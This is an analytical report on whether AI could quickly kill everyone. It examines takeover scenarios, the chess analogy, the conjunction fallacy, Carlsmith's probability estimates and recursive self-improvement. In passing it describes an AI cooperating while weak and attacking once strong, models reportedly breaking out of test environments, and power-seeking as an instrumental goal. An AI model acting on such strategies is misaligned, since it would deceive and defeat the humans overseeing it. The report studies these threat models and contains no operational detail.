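# Fast and total AI takeover: what a credible scenario would have to specify

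## The claim that AI could kill everyone quickly, and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's decisive resources and institutions against human wishes. Mathematicians, novelists and computer scientists have written about versions of it since at least the 1960s. In the version that alarms people most, an AI far more capable than any person quickly takes control, and nobody survives.

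That version reached a very large audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so readers could connect the warning to recent events.

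Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as its makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, though he also called the risk from current systems low.

Columnists and bloggers then asked how AI would do this. "But how, exactly? What are the specifics?" wrote Steinberg in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a Chicago Sun-Times column. He put the question to Google's Gemini, which replied that an AI with the wrong objective "neutralizes the obstacle" if humans get in its way. Steinberg responded, "Again, how?" Coxon himself conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) included his remark alongside a list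 of candidates: nuclear war, an engineered disease, and a planet turned into paper clip factories.

Lists like that one do not answer Steinberg, because they name the means of death but not how an AI would come to use them. They also mix two dangers that Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, separates: people using AI as a weapon, and people losing control of AI. In the biological scenario that ABC News takes from the research organisation RAND, humans plan and carry out the attack, which is not the danger Coxon was warning about.

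### Five claims in one

"AI could quickly kill everyone" packs together five claims:

1. An AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. It takes control of the world.
3. It kills people on a vast scale.
4. It kills all of them.
5. All this happens fast.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an AI may excel at mathematics, science and software and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. An AI that did control the power stations, factories and armies might leave people alive because it needed their labour or because nothing it was doing required their deaths. If it did start killing people, it could kill billions without causing extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so whatever destroys the world's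 institutions would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors. This is the central objection in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* by the blogger Archer (2026), and Michael Vermeer of RAND has argued that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". Finally, extinction could be slow if an AI in control let the human population dwindle over centuries.

The arithmetic of such a chain is simple. Write C for the leap in capability, T for takeover, K for mass killing, E for extinction and F for speed. The chance of the whole is then

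P(C) × P(T given C) × P(K given C, T) × P(E given C, T, K) × P(F given all four).

Setting all five factors at 80% gives a result of about 33%, and setting them all at 99% gives about 95%. Much of the disagreement is about how high the factors should be. People who hold the strong claim think that once an AI is vastly more able than its opponents and aimed at the wrong thing, all the later steps are nearly certain. Their critics see five separate steps, each of which could fail. The formula can't settle that disagreement, and it covers only this route, not people killing with the help of AI.

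### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

This report distinguishes three outcomes. Takeover is the event defined at the start, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real say over the future. Extinction means that no humans remain.

Humans could be disempowered without an AI takeover if governments and companies willingly handed over one decision after another, because the AI decided better, until they could no longer take back control. Humans would have lost their say, but no AI would have seized anything. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route of this kind, and add that delegation alone is harmless as long as people can still revoke it.

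Humanity could be disempowered without going extinct, for example if billions of people were healthy and prosperous but their wishes no longer affected where civilisation goes. Extinction could also happen without any takeover, if a human group used AI to build a weapon that killed everyone, including themselves.

Public debate seldom distinguishes between these. People use "p(doom)" for their guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Specialists blur the distinction too. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into camps and call one the "extinction doctrine", but acknowledge that it includes scenarios where humanity survives under permanent subjugation. They defend the label by arguing that such outcomes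 are as grave and irrevocable as extinction. That may be so, but an argument that AI would subjugate humanity does not show that it would kill everyone.

### The vocabulary of the mechanism

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the case in which each round of gains comes faster than the last, until progress reaches some limit. The loop can run without an explosion, because if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, better AI may only keep the pace steady.

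An AI's optimisation target is the outcome its choices tend to bring about, which may differ from what its makers intended. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the well-known example of an AI that is given the task of making paper clips and, without hating anyone, turns all available matter into paper clips, including people.

An instrumental goal is something, such as resources or continued operation, that an agent seeks because it helps with many other aims. The paper clip maker and an AI built to cure diseases would both seek electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this reasoning but caution that whether a system behaves this way depends on the system and its constraints, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

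A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others combined. The actor does not have to be an AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect that the first country to build superintelligence will gain such a lead while keeping the superintelligence under control.

### What "fast" measures

"Fast" may refer to any of three periods in a takeover story: the time AI takes to go from matching people at AI research to superintelligence, from superintelligence to control of the world, or from control to human extinction. Writers switch between them without saying so.

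*The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, says that AI systems with human-level generality are "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. One of its examples is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training from scratch. The example shows that AI progress does not naturally stop at human ability. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress in other areas, because a Go program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, while an AI system working to improve AI has to run experiments.

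The researcher David Dalrymple, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, splits the durations differently, expecting an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years and extinction in ten to twenty. That leaves at least five years between the two. A headline could accurately call his forecast fast or slow, depending on which event it described.

A takeover could be sudden even if AI progress is gradual. In some scenarios, an AI cooperates while it is too weak to win and attacks once it can. People would see years of steady, useful progress and then be defeated very quickly. Conversely, an AI might become superintelligent in a few months but then take decades to build the factories and machines it would need to control the world.

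Forecasts with a deadline do not directly give any of the three durations. "Within the next decade" counts from today, so the ten years must cover the time until AI matches human AI researchers, then the time to superintelligence, the time to control and the time to extinction. If Hubinger has an AI takeover in mind, and if Dalrymple is right that the last stage takes five years or more, the earlier stages must fit into at most five years of Hubinger's decade.

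### Where the idea came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay on what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one better than people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. MIRI credits the term "intelligence explosion" to him.

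In a 1983 magazine piece, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a "singularity", a point past which prediction fails. In a 1993 essay, he expected that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held the first long public debate about takeover speed in 2008, on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread through trade and copying, as in earlier economic revolutions, leaving no one able to take over. Most later disagreement about takeover speed goes back to this debate. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought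 the subject to universities and the heads of technology companies, and made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term.

By May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no mechanism or timescale.

### Who holds the claim now

The main proponents of the strong claim are Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, who together wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The argument rests on four propositions: AI will not stall at the human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and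 building such a system would be lethal. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his p(doom) at 99.99%.

A larger group thinks the danger is real but the outcome is far from settled. It includes Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and his own range is 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10% to 25%, but for "a catastrophic outcome", which people might survive. *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a lower estimate of a few percent and still calls for much more work on the problem. A commenter there guessed that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, starting from how long mammal species usually last, though none of those species built a rival to itself.

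None of these numbers comes from a tested method. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed AI cause an extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public takes a scientist's "10%" as an expert estimate. Hinton has called such figures, including his own, "a wild guess".

Others reject the claim outright. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" that helps the labs recruit. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the story on everyone else and that the framing needs challenging more than the probability does. The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests a commercial motive, which is that frightened governments write rules that rich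 companies can meet and new competitors cannot. These points are a good reason to discount the testimony of insiders, on which the September alarm largely relied. But they don't bear on whether the five claims are true, since a company may profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" reject the claim more directly. They deny the step from capability to control, because they expect AI to take over much human work but not to give anyone the means to defeat everyone else.

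Some informed people have not made up their minds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in September to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed because he does not know how worried he should be, and that people who take the risk seriously had long had replies to his earlier reasons for dismissing it.

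## What a takeover scenario has to specify, and whether the argument needs one

A full answer to Steinberg's question, "how, exactly?", would name an AI system and a sequence of events, and explain why each event leads to the next. Sienicki and Sienicki propose checking such an answer with what they call the pathway-and-barrier approach. They write the scenario as a chain of events linked by arrows, and ask what would cause each transition and what barrier might prevent it. In their illustration, an AI system starts down a hazardous path, the effects reach the real world and spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild something also fail. "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument," they write. Proof that an AI can break into computer systems, for example, supports an early arrow but isn't evidence about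 whether anyone would survive. A barrier that holds at any essential arrow stops that pathway, though a different pathway may avoid it.

This chain begins when the AI is already dangerous and includes no timings. To support the claim that AI could *quickly* kill everyone, it would also have to specify where the dangerous system came from, what its goals are, and how long each stage takes.

### The seven questions

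A complete scenario has to answer these:

1. Which system is it, and what access and resources does it have? A model that can only answer questions is in a very different position from thousands of copies that run a company's servers and spend its money.
2. How fast does its capability grow, by what mechanism, and what limits the growth? "Recursive self-improvement" names a mechanism. To get a rate, one also has to estimate how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and how long the experiments take.
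3. What does the system aim at, and does the aim survive its own redesign? An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the problem its makers faced, which is getting a new system to pursue the intended goal. If it can't solve that problem, it may have a reason to hold back.
4. Why does that aim lead to people's deaths, and not to control over them, trade with them or neglect?
5. How does ability become control, and how long does each stage take? Knowing how to run a factory does not provide one.
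6. Why do detection, rivals and resistance not stop it? The rivals include other AI systems, some of them perhaps nearly as capable and still working for people.
7. Why does nobody survive, and what keeps the machines running afterwards? Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to keep power, chips and machines going without human labour. An AI that kills everyone before reaching that point will stop when the power stations do.

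The answers also have to be compatible, because a scenario can fail even if each answer is plausible on its own. Very fast growth makes it easier to explain why nobody detects the AI in time, but it leaves less time to build the machines that would replace human workers. An AI that hides for years has that time, but it can't build factories on a scale that anyone would notice.

### Hand-waving

Hand-waving means stating that a step happens without giving a mechanism, a rate or a limit that anyone could check. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that self-improvement "could lead to rapid capability jumps that outpace our ability to understand" or control AI systems. The sentence doesn't specify what the AI would change about itself, whether "rapid" means a week or ten years, or what would end the jumps. It comes from an introduction, where some compression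 is normal, but this vagueness is a problem when a case for fast takeover relies on it.

MIRI pictures superintelligence, at minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people, and infers that every week would bring "an additional two hundred years of scientific progress". Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, but this counts only the time spent thinking, and scientific progress also requires tests. MIRI concedes this, comparing the AI to a very fast car that still has to sit in traffic, but argues that careful planning, simulation and very small machines would shorten the tests.

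MIRI acknowledges that waiting for experiments would limit the speed of an AI's research but doesn't say by how much, and the amount matters enormously. Suppose that a tenth of the time a research project takes today is spent waiting for experiments, and that an AI cannot shorten the wait. Then even infinitely fast thought would make the project only ten times faster, and a week would yield ten weeks of progress instead of the two hundred years implied by MIRI's rate.

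Mathematical notation doesn't help by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither term has an agreed scale, so the equation only restates the question of how far capability exceeds control. They add that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have some margin.

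### The argument from chess

Many people who expect the worst reply that nobody needs a scenario. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak chess player can't guess which moves Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will make against an ordinary grandmaster, but can predict that Kasparov will win. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but can predict that they will get there. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, applies the idea to humanity: "The world is a larger chess board", and at some point machines may make better moves on it than people do.

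The chess comparison refutes one bad objection, that an attack won't happen if nobody can describe it in advance. How much more it shows depends on how closely the world resembles the chess game.

In Yudkowsky's account, the passenger can predict the arrival at the airport by knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. Kasparov's victory is likewise predictable because everyone knows what he is trying to do. But MIRI thinks it hopeless to name a superintelligence's final goal in advance. It predicts only the instrumental goals, chiefly resources and control, and holds that most final goals leave no room for people. So the chess argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the AI gets what it wants. It is a further claim that this would include everyone's death, and the fourth question concerns the grounds for it. MIRI's comparison with Stockfish, the leading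 chess program, is meant only to illustrate how relentlessly a superintelligence would pursue an objective, as a commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* points out. It doesn't imply that chess programs will become dangerous.

Chess is also a closed game, in which both players see the whole board and nothing outside it matters. In the real world, outcomes depend heavily on accidents and on facts that nobody has. In some contests, extra intelligence also stops helping quite early. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. MIRI replies that openness favours the stronger side, because real life offers far more options than chess, and people could foresee a hundred kinds of attack and still miss the one that comes. This is persuasive about the number of options but less so about long plans, because a plan that has to survive accidents needs slack, which takes extra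 time or resources.

Chess and Go have fixed rules that a program knows in full, whereas an AI inventing technology would have to learn nature's rules partly by experiment. Defenders answer that people know nature's rules imperfectly too, so this is where the abler side gains most. MIRI's analogy is a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. The analogy is right about which side has the advantage, but the modern army arrives with weapons that took nine hundred years of mining, manufacture and trial and error to produce. A scenario has to specify how the AI would get through the equivalent work.

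Finally, chess players start with equal armies, whereas an AI would start with no army, no land and no power station that people couldn't switch off. Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces offer evidence on how much such a disadvantage matters. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the blogger titotal, a modest amateur, won nine games out of ten against the program Stockfish when it played without its queen. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* proposes a general rule that a pawn is worth roughly 200 points on the Elo rating scale. By that rule, the program AlphaZero, rated about 3,500, should play like a 1,500-rated amateur without its queen, and any grandmaster should beat it easily.

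One commenter on titotal's experiment objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is far behind it gives up most of its chances to attack. A program designed to anticipate human mistakes does much better. Results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) support the objection. A version of the Leela program gave up its queen in return for a knight and played titled players at blitz, with three minutes a side. It scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organiser, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games on those terms. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The program performed at a rating of about 2,580, compared with the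 2,100 to 2,300 predicted by the pawn rule.

So intelligence can make up for a larger handicap than the sceptics' arithmetic allowed, but the same results show how much this depends on the time limit. The program's rating was over a hundred points higher before its opponents got the extra second, though they had also had more practice by then. Kaufman is sure that its results would get noticeably worse with every added minute. If the analogy holds at all, it holds best for a fast takeover, in which people have no time to work out what is happening. A takeover that needed ten years would be more like a slow game, and we can't use the chess argument to work out how long a takeover would take, because that depends on the answers to the second and fifth questions. The analogy also leaves out an advantage for the AI, because people, unlike chess pieces, can be bribed or persuaded to change sides,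 and they may simply hand over the factories.

Scenarios have a practical use even if the chess argument is sound. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that a remedy for one kind of disaster may make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might help against loss of control, but guarding against a few people using AI to seize power calls for spreading access and opening the labs to scrutiny. A government that knows only that it would lose can't choose between these policies.

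### Why detail persuades

One drawback of scenarios is that added detail can make them seem more likely when it cannot make them so. In an experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description fit Linda better, and people mistook the better fit for a higher probability.

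The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, raised the Linda problem against *AI 2027*, a dated story of AI takeover by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Each event added to such a story makes it more vivid but less likely, because one more thing has to happen. If a story has six independent steps with an 80% chance each, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Marcus supposed eight independent steps at 5% each, which gives about four chances in a hundred billion. He called the 5% generous but gave no argument for it, and his result is so small almost entirely because of that number.

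In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages is misleading. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in arguments like this. People forget to update each stage's probability on the success of the earlier stages, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

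A small calculation shows the effect of the first mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out far stronger than its opponents. If it does, each of the six steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Each step taken alone then has an 80% chance, but the chance of all six is half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.65⁶, which is about 41%, not 0.8⁶, or 26%. Someone who had watched the first five steps happen should put the chance of the sixth at 91%, because by then the AI is probably far stronger than its opponents.

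Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether doctors could one day revive frozen bodies. Kaufman disagreed, replying that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that he had wanted the answer to come out high. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he argues that working through the steps is a good discipline when there is little else to go on, and notes that Yudkowsky offers only two cases of its failing. Two cases are weak evidence against the method, but they do give people reason for care in how they use it.

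Adding routes to takeover raises its probability only up to the limit set by the steps they share. If the last two of the six steps can happen in any of three independent ways, each with a 64% chance, at least one works 95% of the time, and the chance of the whole scenario rises from 26% to 39%. Further routes add almost nothing, because they all depend on the first four steps, which cap the total at 41%. MIRI writes that an AI could try many approaches at once and "only one of them needs to work". This is true of the approaches, but it doesn't make the shared steps more likely to succeed. It also leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt may alert people.

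In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argues that survival, rather than ruin, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. The world has to be in a state where someone can use AI to prevent disaster, researchers have to solve the technical problem of controlling its aims in time, and the organisation that gets there first has to behave well. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and grants that the requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. He attributes the correlation to humanity's general competence, which he thinks the American response to Covid showed to be low.

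Titotal objected in the comments that the list left out the premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by pointing to how bad people are at mental arithmetic and how quickly AI overtook them at Go. This repeats the chess argument and has the same gaps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* adds that a long list of routes can make anything look likely if the probability of each is slightly overestimated, and that this is harder to catch because people seldom write the numbers down and just call the case "disjunctive".

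### An estimate with its premises on show

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the fullest model of how to assign a probability to each premise. It covers the period up to 2070 and AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

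| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
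| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to above 10%. Anyone who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, and the other original figures then also give about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the two premises at 40%: how hard it is to get an AI's aims right, and whether a serious failure would grow into a total one. Because each premise has its own number, a critic can say which one is wrong and why, which isn't possible with a single figure of 10%.

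The estimate doesn't answer all seven questions, and Carlsmith didn't design it to. It ends in disempowerment, so it leaves open whether anyone dies, and it contains no durations. A person could accept every figure in the table and still think fast extinction is very unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that one multiplication covering all kinds of AI catastrophe would hide the differences between them, since different barriers would stop a power-seeking AI and a reckless government.

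### Proof of possibility, illustration or forecast

How much the conjunction problem matters depends on what a scenario is for. To refute the claim that AI takeover is impossible, a single chain of events in which every step could happen is enough, even if the whole chain is wildly improbable. But the scenario has to specify every step, because any step it leaves out might be the impossible one.

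A scenario used as an illustration has a lower standard to meet. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) works through a scenario in which people misuse a superintelligence, and says he does not intend it to convince anyone to worry. He uses it to show how the two sides usually argue, with an objection, a repair to the scenario and a further objection, so it would miss the point to complain that events won't go that way.

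A forecast claims that its events are likely, or at least more likely than the alternatives, so it should give probabilities and some account of those alternatives. Marcus quotes *AI 2027*'s description of its story as a "best guess" and objects that he finds neither, which is a fair complaint about a forecast. He also objects that nothing explains how each AI system in the story produces the more impressive one after it. If he is right, this undermines the scenario even as a proof of possibility. Writers misuse a scenario if they defend it as merely illustrative when someone questions a step and later cite it as a reason to expect the ending.

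### Details that writers withhold

Some gaps in takeover scenarios are deliberate. *Michael Nielsen’s notes on existential risk* describes a "persuasion paradox". The most direct way to show that AI could cause extinction is to describe a path to it, and the argument gets stronger as the description gets more concrete. But a description concrete enough to convince a sceptic might also be concrete enough for someone to follow, so strengthening the argument adds to the danger.

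This is a legitimate reason. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a very simple kind of bomb was possible, but refused to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. Nobody seems to have built one, but just knowing that something can be done helps anyone trying to do it.

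If a writer withholds a takeover plan, readers can't tell whether the plan is sound, would collapse under an expert's first question, or doesn't exist. An argument missing its central step can't serve as a proof of possibility for anyone who hasn't seen that step. It would be wrong to treat the writer's silence as evidence for the argument, or to treat responsible silence as an admission of defeat. Specialists could examine the missing step in confidence and publish only their judgement, which would give outsiders some evidence, provided they trusted the specialists.

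Secrecy is also necessary for less of the scenario than people sometimes suppose. Without giving anyone a weapon, a writer can fully explain where an AI runs, how quickly it improves, what it aims at and why that aim would be fatal. Even for the later stages, a writer can leave out every method and still state how long the AI needs, how much industry it must control first and who could notice.

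## Recursive self-improvement: how the feedback works and when it speeds up

Most stories of fast takeover attribute the AI's rapid improvement to "recursive self-improvement", a phrase people use for very different things. Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, note that some people apply it to any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for AI that improves with no human help. The researchers stopped using it as a technical term in their own work. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, charts the vocabulary since 1965 and finds that most of the terms appear only once.

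### From self-play to a loop without people

The program AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it got no better at designing programs. As the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), people had designed its learning method, and that method stayed fixed.

Some AI systems change parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software of its own coding agent and tests the changes on programming problems. Some of the changes make it better at finding further improvements. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes and tests algorithms, including some that Google uses to train the language model inside it. These discoveries cut the model's training time by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). This is real feedback, but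 halving the training time would take about seventy such savings.

In both cases people still run the research programme and AI speeds up parts of it, so the pace depends heavily on the parts that people still do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concerns AI that replaces the researchers. Such a system would choose the research questions, design the experiments, and build and test the next system. People would still make the chips and run the power stations. A loop that needs no people would also have to include the mines, the chip factories and the repairs.

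An intelligence explosion in software requires AI that can replace the researchers, but that AI could still depend on people to keep it running. A scenario that ends with everyone dead eventually requires AI that can also sustain itself without people, and evidence that AI can replace researchers isn't evidence that it can do this.

Klainerman doubts that AI will replace researchers. Biologists can make many of the components of a living cell but can't get them to sustain one another, and he sees the same gap between today's partial successes and a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. He also asks how a system that optimises for goals people set could invent new concepts, such as calculus or genetics. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but the loop doesn't need a conceptual breakthrough in every round if ordinary improvements are large enough and come quickly enough. The comparison with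 cells can't establish whether that condition holds.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or building more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate feedback loops and estimates how each would behave once AI did all the work in it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Room for improvement |
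|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers and equipment makers | Months to refit factories, many more to print the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

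The software and chip technology feedback loops together have an estimated 75% chance of speeding up, and all three loops together have a 90% chance. These estimates are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design speeds up growth unless raw materials run short. The software loop could produce explosive progress within months, but it is the most likely to stall because doubling software research may not double the efficiency of software. If it does stall, superintelligence might arrive only after years of building factories, a case that Davidson and colleagues say few people have thought about.

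Even the software loop has delays. In 2014 Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as a transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now consider this very unlikely, because chips are limited and new models take months to train. In a forecasting model they cite, the transition takes months even under very aggressive assumptions.

### The argument from Good to Chalmers

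Good's premises were that an ultraintelligent machine would beat people at every intellectual activity, and that designing machines is one such activity. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The premises support the claim that the machine would be a better designer than its makers, but they don't justify the word "unquestionably", because the machine might need ten years to design a slightly better one, which might then need twenty years to design the next.

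The philosopher David Chalmers set out a fuller version in 2010, with three premises:

1. People will build AI as intelligent as a human.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after. By this he means a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Chalmers supports with his proportionality thesis. The thesis is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent systems.

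Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good said, the total gain depends on how much better each one is. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 73 generations produce a thousandfold gain. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is nine-tenths the size of the one before, intelligence never reaches three times the starting level, however many generations follow. Good's thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes.

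Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, differed only a little from an average person in ability but enormously in what he designed. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many people as intelligent as Turing could not have done what he did. Both objections succeed, and a single person's career can't establish how gains will behave over dozens of generations.

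### Thorstad's wider case, and the replies

Thorstad also argues that growth of this kind is implausible in general. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but by the end a given amount of research achieved an eighteenth of what it had at the start.

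The chip figures can support the opposite conclusion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count. Davidson and colleagues also report about five, using computing power per dollar. Ideas got harder to find, but if every doubling of the transistor count had also doubled research effort, as it might in an automated loop, progress would have sped up. Forethought likewise argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in software. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on how steep the diminishing returns are.

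Thorstad answers that rates measured in the past may not last. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Physical limits and bottlenecks could make AI progress level off in the same way. Defenders of the explosion accept that limits exist but think they are far away. The trillionfold estimate for software rests on two guesses, either of which could be badly wrong. The first is that the first AI to match top human experts will need about a hundred thousand times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning. The second is that software could then improve about ten-millionfold beyond the brain.

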